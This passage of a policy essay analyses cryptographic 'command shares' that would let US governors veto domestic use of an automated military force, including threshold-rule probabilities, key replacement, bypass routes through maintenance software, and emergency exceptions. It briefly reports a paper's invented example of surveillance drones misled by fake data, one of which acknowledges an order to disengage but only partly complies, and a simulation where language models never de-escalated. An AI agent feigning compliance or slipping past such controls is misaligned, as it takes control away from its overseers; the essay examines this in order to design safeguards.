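A designer could build an exception for cases like Little Rock into the lock by giving a court its own key. If a judge found that a state was defying court orders, her signature could replace the host governor's, and the president could enforce the law without breaking the lock. But people would then have a reason to pressure that judge, so it would be safer to give the key to a panel.

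An order can also include limits. If the holders authorize 200 machines at one building for ten days, the machines should stop on the eleventh day without anyone having to sue.

### Who can replace the keys

A federalization order immediately removes Guard members from their governor's command by changing their duty status. Machines have no duty status, so the equivalent step is to issue new keys for authorizing commands, or to install software that checks for different keys. Whoever can do this commands the machines, however the law divides command between the governor and the president.

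Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to spot this problem. They work for a security company and their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but the reasoning is simple enough to check. They list every way a system could carry out an action, including through updates and repairs, and identify the smallest groups of people who could complete each one. In one example, a device signs documents only if one office sends a command and another accepts it. But a third office is allowed to install maintenance software, which it can use to produce a signature without the other two. A chart of the approval process would show two independent checks, even though the third office can bypass both.

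The example of a payment that needs two approvals out of three is even closer to governors' shares. If the same office can reset all three approvers' lost credentials, the three approvals count as one. Fifty governors would be no more independent than those approvers if one federal help desk could reset all their keys.

Abolishing the power to replace keys would not solve this. If a hurricane or a cyberattack destroyed 25 governors' shares, the remaining 25 could not approve anything, and the force would stay locked until somebody issued new shares. Shares also need replacing when governors leave office, and 36 states held elections for governor in November 2026.

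Replacing a governor's share is awkward in Shamir's scheme because the old shares still work together. The dealer can keep the secret 7 but choose a new line, f(x) = 7 + 5x, which gives the holders 1, 6 and 0 instead of 10, 2 and 5. Someone who combines the president's old share with Ohio's new one gets 3, which is not the secret, but any two of the old shares still give 7. In the same way, a president could ignore the current governors and get his approvals from 26 former ones who had kept shares from the same issue. To prevent that, somebody would have to change the secret key and then the public key in every machine. After a disputed election, somebody would also have to decide who the governor was before giving her a share.

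The best available answer is to require at least as many approvals for changes to keys and software as for an order to use the force. The drawback is that engineers would need governors' agreement to fix an urgent fault. Keeping the part that checks signatures small and separate could reduce this problem, because that part would rarely need changing and engineers could update the rest more freely. But the check would be pointless if any other software could fire the weapons by itself. It would also help if machines adopted a new key only thirty days after a public announcement, so that governors would at least have time to go to court.

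The people with legal authority over the machines could also differ from those who actually control them, which rarely happens with soldiers. If Congress abolished the governors' shares, the machines would still need governors' signatures until somebody removed that requirement. Technicians could remove it without any legal authority, and the machines would obey the president the same day.

### Every force that could do the same job

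The Marines sent to Los Angeles were not part of Governor Newsom's National Guard, so a veto over the Guard would not have stopped them. A lock on one kind of machine would have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues state more formally that a veto prevents an action only along the routes it governs.

The shares would therefore have to cover forces according to what they can do. A list of weapons or agencies would soon be out of date, and an unarmed delivery drone may need only a cheap attachment to become a weapon. A more useful test would be to add up everything the president could use without governors' approval, including police robots, contractors' machines and human soldiers, and ask whether it would be enough to take control of a city or the capital. A few small gaps might be harmless. It might also be reasonable to leave human soldiers outside the rule, because they can refuse orders,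 as long as there are enough of them for a refusal to matter.

### Recognizing domestic use

If governors' approval is necessary only within the United States, the machines must be able to detect whether they are there. A machine can find its position from satellite signals, but an enemy can jam or fake those, so a designer would have to decide whether the machines need approval when their position is uncertain. Requiring it would mean that an enemy could paralyse an American force abroad by jamming its signals, but without that requirement a president could use the force in Ohio without the governors' approval by jamming its signals there.

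Location isn't enough either. A drone over Virginia might be chasing a foreign missile or watching a protest, and a machine on a ship outside American waters could fire at a target in Boston. The rule would have to consider where the effects fall and whom the machine is acting against, which are harder for software to judge than the machine's position.

A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that a machine will do what the holders meant. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposes a framework for governing military AI agents, describes how planted intelligence or fake sensor readings can mislead an agent that interprets instructions in ordinary language. Sahoo writes, "The command is authentic; the interpretation is manipulated". In the paper's invented example, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an adversary feeds them false data about a target, and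 three of them accept it. When the commander tells those three to ignore the target, two comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere.

Governors who had approved such a mission might find it just as hard to call off. Approvals that expired automatically would be safer for them than ones they had to cancel, because a cancellation has to reach the machine and change its behaviour.

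Sahoo proposes tests that governors could adapt. Before deployment, operators write down what typical instructions should mean, another team tries to mislead the machines, and testers compare the machines' interpretations with the intended meanings. He also proposes giving each agent a budget for actions that are hard to undo. Every action uses up part of the budget, and when it runs out, the agent has to stop and ask a human. In domestic operations, it could ask the share holders. No experiment in the paper shows that these measures work, and a governor's staff would need unusual expertise to run the tests themselves.

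### Who maintains the machines

Federal money gave Washington power over the Guard that the law did not, and machines would depend on their suppliers even more than the Guard did, because they need spare parts, batteries, ammunition, maps and software updates. If the federal government did all the maintenance, it could weaken the governors' lock through a routine update, or let the locked machines decay while it bought others. If the states did it all, a governor could disable part of the national defence by neglecting maintenance.

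A private company might also end up with this power. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) describe how a supplier can influence a military without giving an order, by building its own restrictions into a model, changing the model in an update, or withdrawing it. Their main example is the early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by treating the company as a supply chain risk.

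Wei and Shu want the state to be able to keep a particular version of a model, return to an earlier one and replace the supplier. That would protect the military from a company, but the proposal treats the state as a single owner. If governors held shares, two parts of the state would distrust each other, and each would need a way to check the software. Both could employ engineers with access to the code, and the machines could be built to accept an update only if both teams had signed it.

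Two-person control of this kind is already an ordinary security measure. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes NIST's version, under which two authorised people must approve especially sensitive commands. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating these people to make collusion less likely, and to weigh the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. Rotation would matter here because federal and state engineers who had worked together for ten years might trust each other too much.

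Governors would also need their own copy of the machines' records. If the office that sends out the machines also keeps the only log, it can decide afterwards what the official account will be.

### What is lost when no soldier can refuse

Forethought worries that automation would remove the people whose refusal can stop a coup. Governors could replace some of that protection, but they would decide beforehand, from a description of the operation. A soldier can see whether the people in front of her are armed rebels or students before she decides, and she can refuse to fire while still guarding the building.

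A president who wanted 26 governors' signatures would need to persuade or threaten 26 people, but a plotter with a human army depends on thousands of soldiers and can't be sure in advance which of them will go along. Soldiers can also testify about what happened, while machines would leave only the records that somebody had chosen to keep. Much of what the public knows about the Los Angeles deployment came out at a trial where the troops' own commander testified.

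Most importantly, soldiers can refuse even when every official agrees. At Kent State, where the president would probably have backed the governor, the soldiers on the hill were the last people who could have prevented the shooting.

But they fired, which is the main reason not to idealise human soldiers. In the cases from 1957 to 2026 described earlier, Guard members almost always obeyed whoever commanded them at the time. Refusal has sometimes been harmful too, as when militia officers at Portland in 1814 refused to serve under regular officers while the British were close. Machines don't panic, and properly built ones would not shoot if the holders had signed an order forbidding it.

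It would be unwise to expect the machines to show the reluctance that is lost when they replace soldiers. Küsters and Conradie, who study the military use of AI for a European think tank, cite a simulated nuclear crisis in which three language models never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. Models may behave differently in the field, and a military could train its own to be more cautious. Still, the experiment does not support the hope that a generally capable model will also be restrained.

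### How close today's forces are

No source described here reports a fully automated force. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, April 2026) describes militaries that have automated parts of the work while people remain in charge of the rest. Ukraine is probably the furthest along in using robots at the front. President Zelenskyy reported that his forces had taken an enemy position with only ground robots and drones, and had carried out more than 22,000 robotic missions in three months. An unmanned vehicle usually still has a remote operator, and people to load and repair it. Ukraine is also using battlefield data to train models that pick out targets.

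The United States and Israel have automated more of the work of finding targets. The American Maven Smart System helps operators identify and strike targets, and sends proposed strikes up the chain of command for approval. Küsters and Conradie cite investigative reports that Israel's Habsora system recommended sites to bomb in Gaza faster than any team of human analysts could. In both countries, a person formally approves or rejects every target.

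Küsters and Conradie argue that this approval often means little. People tend to trust machine output that looks certain, especially when they are tired or in a hurry, and they may not be able to see why the machine chose a target. An army can thus lose much of the benefit of human refusal even with plenty of humans in it. A governor might likewise sign as automatically as a tired targeting officer if the machines' software drafted the request, supplied the evidence and prompted for an answer within ten minutes.

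In the domestic deployments of 2025 and 2026, soldiers still stood guard, patrolled and helped with arrests. Taking over a country would require much of this work, which is harder to automate than choosing targets from the air. But a president could make refusals matter less without replacing every soldier. If one unit with drones could do what used to take ten, he could choose a loyal unit and would not need the others to obey.

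This makes it hard to say when governors would need their shares, but that uncertainty would be a poor excuse for regulating late. Nobody knows what the robots of 2040 will look like, but it is already clear that somebody will hold their keys and write their updates. Küsters and Conradie reject a similar excuse for AI targeting, that nobody understands a new technology's effects until it is too embedded to change, because researchers had identified the main dangers years before militaries used the systems.

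## How different share rules trade misuse against delay

Engineers could build almost any approval rule into the machines' lock, so somebody would have to choose one. A stricter rule makes it harder for a president to misuse the force but more likely that the force will stand idle when a state needs it. A rough calculation shows how much protection against misuse or delay each rule gives up, and some rules that look alike have very different results.

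### Five rules

| Rule | When the machines may act | Governors needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Host governor | The governor of the state where they will operate approves, even if the enemy is foreign | 1 |
| 26 of 50 | At least 26 governors approve | 25 |
| 34 of 50 | At least 34 governors approve | 17 |
| Default approval | Fewer than 25 governors object within a set time | 25 |
| Host governor, domestic use only | The host governor approves, but defence against a foreign attack needs no approval | 1 at home, none for foreign defence |

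Every rule also requires the president's approval, so governors could never send the force out by themselves. Two-thirds of the 50 governors means at least 34.

### The assumptions

Nobody has measured how governors would use a command share, so the numbers below are assumptions.

- When a president tries to misuse the force, each governor of his own party approves with probability 0.9 and each governor of the other party with probability 0.1.
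- In a real emergency, the president can reach each governor in time with probability 0.8. A governor he reaches approves with probability 0.95, whatever her party, so he gets each approval with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.
- Each governor decides independently of the others.

The party split among governors is public record, but it keeps changing. Republicans held 27 governorships for most of 2025 and 26 just before the November 2026 elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats capture governorships in Texas and other GOP-controlled states* (2026). Once the winners take office, Democrats will hold 30 and President Trump's party 20, according to CBS News' *Alaska elects Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, the first Democrat governor since 1998*.

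### How often each rule blocks misuse

Under the host rule, the result follows directly from the assumption that an opposing host governor blocks the order 90% of the time and an allied one 10%. From January 2027, Democrats will govern all of the 12 most populous states except Florida. They include Texas, where Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott, who had offered the president his Guard for use in Chicago. A Republican president would therefore expect a refusal in most of the big states, but not in Florida.

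Under a threshold rule that requires 26 approvals, a president with 27 allied governors and 23 opponents can expect 27 × 0.9 + 23 × 0.1 = 26.6 approvals. The actual number will usually fall within two or three of that, and there is a 30% chance that it falls below 26 and the governors stop him. With 20 allies, he can expect only 21 approvals, and they stop him 98% of the time.

| Rule | 27 allied governors (2025) | 20 allied governors (from January 2027) | 30 allied governors (a Democratic president with the same governors) |
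|---|---|---|---|
| 26 of 50 | 30% | 98% | 5% |
| 34 of 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98.5% |

How well the 26-of-50 rule works depends mostly on the last few elections for governor. Its chance of stopping the same order more than triples between 2025 and 2027, though the rule itself stays the same. It would barely constrain a Democratic president who faced the governors elected in 2026. The rule is weakest against a president whose party has been winning across the country, who may also be the president best placed to take power. These majorities also do not last. The Los Angeles Times notes that Democrats won a majority of governorships in 2006 and lost it four years later.

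The 34-of-50 rule is much steadier, because no president in the table comes near 34 approvals. But it would not have been steady in 2017, when Republicans held 34 governorships for several months. On the same assumptions, the governors in those months would have blocked a misuse order by a Republican president about 73% of the time.

### If governors vote strictly by party

The assumptions already make governors fairly partisan, with one in ten voting against their party. If none did, the 26-of-50 rule would never have stopped a Republican president in 2025. In the months before the 2026 elections he would have had exactly the 26 approvals he needed, but from January 2027 the same rule would stop him every time. The 34-of-50 rule would stop every president whose party held fewer than 34 governorships, but it would not have stopped the president in late 2017.

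Results for real governors would probably fall between these and the table's, because governors don't decide independently. They talk to each other, and a president's party can pressure all of its governors at once. A refusal by one popular governor might also encourage ten others to refuse. A figure such as 30% is therefore less reliable than it looks. In a narrowly divided country, the 26-of-50 rule is better seen as a gamble on whether a few governors of the president's party would stand up to him.

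Partisanship would matter in real emergencies too. The assumption that 95% of governors would approve a justified order is generous, since governors and the president disagreed in 2024 about whether Texas was being invaded. If governors of the other party approved only half of the justified orders that reached them, a president with 20 allied governors would fail to get 26 approvals about 30% of the time and 34 approvals about 97% of the time.

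Under a two-thirds rule, Eisenhower would have needed the consent of 32 of the 48 governors to act at Little Rock in 1957, so 17 refusals would have stopped him. Seventeen states had required segregated schools until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1954. Not all 17 governors would have sided with Faubus, since Tennessee's and Kentucky's had already sent their own Guards to protect Black students. But a rule strict enough to stop almost any misuse would have come close to letting the segregated states protect one another. A two-thirds rule would therefore need an exception for federal court orders, like the court key described earlier, much more than a simple majority rule would.

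### How often each rule fails in an emergency

If opponents are as willing as allies to approve a justified order, the host rule fails 24% of the time, because it depends on one governor, who may be unreachable. Under the threshold rules, a president can expect 50 × 0.76 = 38 approvals, so the 34-of-50 rule fails only about 7% of the time and the 26-of-50 rule less than 0.01% of the time. Under the 26-of-50 rule, he can act even if any 24 governors don't approve.

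Each governor could name deputies so that the state is easier to reach. If three people can sign for a state and the president can reach each with probability 0.8, he reaches at least one with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. The host rule then fails about 6% of the time (1 − 0.992 × 0.95), almost entirely because the host refuses. The 34-of-50 rule almost never fails.

However, the deputies must decide as the governor would. If any of three people may sign, the president can ask each in turn, so an opposing state where each independently has a 90% chance of refusing a misuse order blocks it only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Some states also elect the lieutenant governor separately, so the obvious deputy may belong to the president's party. A deputy should sign only when the governor can't be reached, and only within written instructions.

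All of this assumes there is time to reach people. A governor who answers within six hours of a riot may not answer within ten minutes of a missile launch. If the chance of reaching each governor falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the 26-of-50 rule fails about 69% of the time, the 34-of-50 rule almost always, and the host rule just over half the time. A threshold rule works well when the expected number of approvals is well above the threshold and badly when it is below. Three deputies for each governor would bring the failures of the 34-of-50 rule back under 1%, but only if each signer's chance of being reached were independent of the others', which would not be true in a cyberattack on the phone network.

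Because of this kind of delay, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* urges caution about two-person control "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". A designer should know beforehand which actions can't wait. Governors could sign in advance for foreseeable emergencies, as they may already do when appointing dual-status commanders.

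Comparing percentages isn't enough to choose a rule, because emergencies and attempted misuse are not equally common or equally bad. If a real emergency came every year and an attempt at misuse once in 50 years, the 34-of-50 rule without deputies would fail in three or four emergencies for each attempt it faced. Many people might die as a result. But a successful coup could end the country's elections permanently, and supporters of shares would reasonably accept a few slow responses to prevent it. They need to say how many, and that question is much easier to answer if the rule includes deputies.

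### Approval by default

Default approval would avoid most of the delay by treating silence as consent, but it would greatly weaken protection against misuse. Assume again that the president's opponents can be reached in time with probability 0.8. If an order stands unless 25 governors object, a president with 27 allies gets away with misuse about 99% of the time. If he instead needs 26 governors to approve, those who can't be reached count against him, and he succeeds about 6% of the time.

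A president could also time an order so that governors are likely to miss it. A 12-hour deadline that begins on Christmas Eve will expire before some governors have read the order. He might first send a hundred harmless orders, so that governors' staff stop reading them carefully.

Requiring fewer objections would make misuse easier to stop. If 17 governors could stop an order, a president with 27 allies would be blocked about 80% of the time, and one with 20 allies about 99%. This rule would also handle partisan governors better than one requiring 34 approvals. If the other party's governors objected to half of the justified orders that reached them, a president with 20 allies would lose about 10% of those orders, compared with 97% under the 34-approval rule. Default approval with a low bar for objections is therefore arguably the best of these rules for slow-moving events, such as floods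 or long deployments.

The delay depends on whether the machines act before the governors' deadline to object. If they wait for the deadline, every emergency response starts late by the full objection period. If they start at once and stop when enough governors object, there is no delay, but a president can do a lot before that happens.

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* lets some federal deployments start before the states have agreed. A state that suffers a natural disaster or grave accident may ask for the armed forces. If the danger reaches more than one state, the federal government may send soldiers to support the police without a request, but it must withdraw them whenever the Bundesrat, the chamber where the state governments sit, demands it. The Bundesrat decides by a majority of all its votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against withdrawal. If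 a state fails to meet its obligations under federal law, however, the federal government needs the Bundesrat's consent before it may force the state to comply.

A designer could copy that division by using default approval for disaster relief and requiring approval beforehand for any action against a state or its people. Germany draws the line somewhat differently, since another article lets soldiers fight armed insurgents until either the Bundesrat or the Bundestag, the elected lower house, tells them to stop. Germany also relies on soldiers to obey the order to withdraw. With machines, an objection might take effect late. NIST points out that when a computer system withdraws someone's access to a file, the change may not apply until that person next tries to open it. A machine that has already accepted its order might likewise carry on until it next checked for permission, so it would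 have to check often and stop if it got no answer.

The United States has tried default approval for emergency powers, with poor results. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can renew a declared emergency each year. The act originally let Congress end one by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. A Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made such votes ineffective, and Congress then changed the law to require either his signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. To avoid the same problem, governors' objections would have to stop the machines directly, with no step that the president could refuse to take.

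### What an enemy would attack

An enemy who wants to keep the machines locked has to silence enough governors to block their release. Under the host rule he needs to silence only one, and he knows which one because he knows where he plans to attack. He could kill her, jam her phone or blackmail her. Under the 34-of-50 rule he needs to silence 17 governors, and under the 26-of-50 rule 25.

Those numbers make the threshold rules look slightly better than they are. On the assumptions above, about 12 governors would fail to approve a justified order even without enemy interference. If an enemy silenced five of the others, the average number of approvals would fall to 33, one too few under the 34-of-50 rule. Under the 26-of-50 rule, the enemy would have to silence 13. Deputies make this harder, since the enemy would have to find several people in each state.

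Making the force harder to paralyse also makes it easier to steal. A spy who had stolen the president's key would need one governor's share under the host rule, 26 or 34 under the threshold rules, and none under default approval.

Default approval has the opposite weakness to the other rules, because killing governors can keep the machines unlocked but cannot lock them. Suppose 25 objections would stop an order and all 30 governors from the party opposing the president would object. Silencing six of them would leave 24 objections, and the order would stand. A president would not need to hurt anyone, since a failure of the message system would have the same effect. Governors would therefore need a way to object that does not pass through a federal network.

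### Combining a host and a threshold

A rule could require 26 approvals, including the host governor's. This would protect both a state whose governor objects and a city like Memphis, whose governor did not object. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets a similar rule on a smaller scale for companies that hold powerful AI models. Two people must approve operations on a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest level of clearance. Without deputies to stand in for governors, the combined rule would fail in at least 24% of emergencies, because the host governor could still be unavailable.

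A designer more worried about delay could let the host decide and allow 34 governors to override her refusal or silence. That would cut the failures from 24% to about 3%, while an opposing host would still block nearly 90% of misuse. It would not protect a city whose governor supports the president. The two designs address opposite fears about the host, and a country could not adopt both for the same operation, but it could use the stricter one for machines that act against people and the looser one for machines that carry sandbags.

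### Attacks on home soil

Giving governors no say over foreign defence removes the objection that they would slow the country down in a war, provided that everyone can tell a foreign attack from a domestic operation. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks smuggled deep into Russia and struck bombers at air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. A similar attack on Texas would begin with trucks on Texan roads, perhaps with local drivers. In the first hour nobody would know whether the attackers were foreign soldiers, hired criminals or American extremists.

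That would reopen the dispute of 1812 over who decides. A president with that power could call a riot a foreign plot. If the host governor decided instead, the 24% failure rate would return when a failure would do the most harm.

A better test might be what the machines would do. Patrolling streets, searching houses, detaining people and firing at people on the ground help a president take over a city, while shooting down missiles and drones or sinking an armed boat does not. The rule could let machines intercept unmanned weapons anywhere over the United States without approval, but require approval for anything they do to people on land. Governors would have no part in most of the decisions that must be made within seconds. They would also have much less reason to argue over labels, although an agency might still call a low flight over a protest an interception.

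This leaves enemy soldiers or saboteurs on American soil. They are rare, but armies exist to fight them, so this case needs some kind of exception.

### Emergency exceptions

An exception lets the president act before seeking the governors' approval, so its limits have to prevent the misuse that their approval would have prevented. NIST describes a model called an audited override, in which an organisation decides beforehand which officials may bypass a lock and in what circumstances, such as a threat to human life, and the system records every use. For a command share, the system should send the record to the governors automatically and at once.

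A record is enough to restrain an official who fears an investigation, but not a president who expects to control the investigators within days. To restrain such a president, the exception has to expire automatically.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is meant to set a time limit on wars abroad. A president who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration kept American forces in the air campaign over Libya past that limit, arguing that their limited role did not amount to "hostilities". Time limits have worked no better at home, as the long deployments in Los Angeles and Washington show. Presidents can usually avoid breaking a time limit by renewing it or redefining what it covers.

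A lock could enforce a limit more strictly than a statute does. The president's key alone might release 300 machines in one county for 12 hours, after which they would stop unless the host governor or 26 governors had approved. He could not use this emergency exception again within a month without the same approval, whatever he called the new emergency. The numbers are guesses, but the cap on machines would stop him from sending everything at once, and the ban on repeats would stop him from running one 12-hour emergency after another.

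A tight exception also carries a risk, because three hundred machines may not be enough against a real landing, and an enemy who knew the cap could plan to attack with more. Governors could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance to a larger release if, for example, several military bases came under attack at once.

No such limit would protect Washington. Three hundred machines could occupy the Capitol, the Supreme Court and the main broadcasters well within 12 hours, and a president might need to use the exception only once. The exception probably shouldn't apply to ground operations in the capital. Human police and soldiers could guard those buildings while the president tried to reach enough governors, and unlike the machines, they could refuse an order to clear the buildings.
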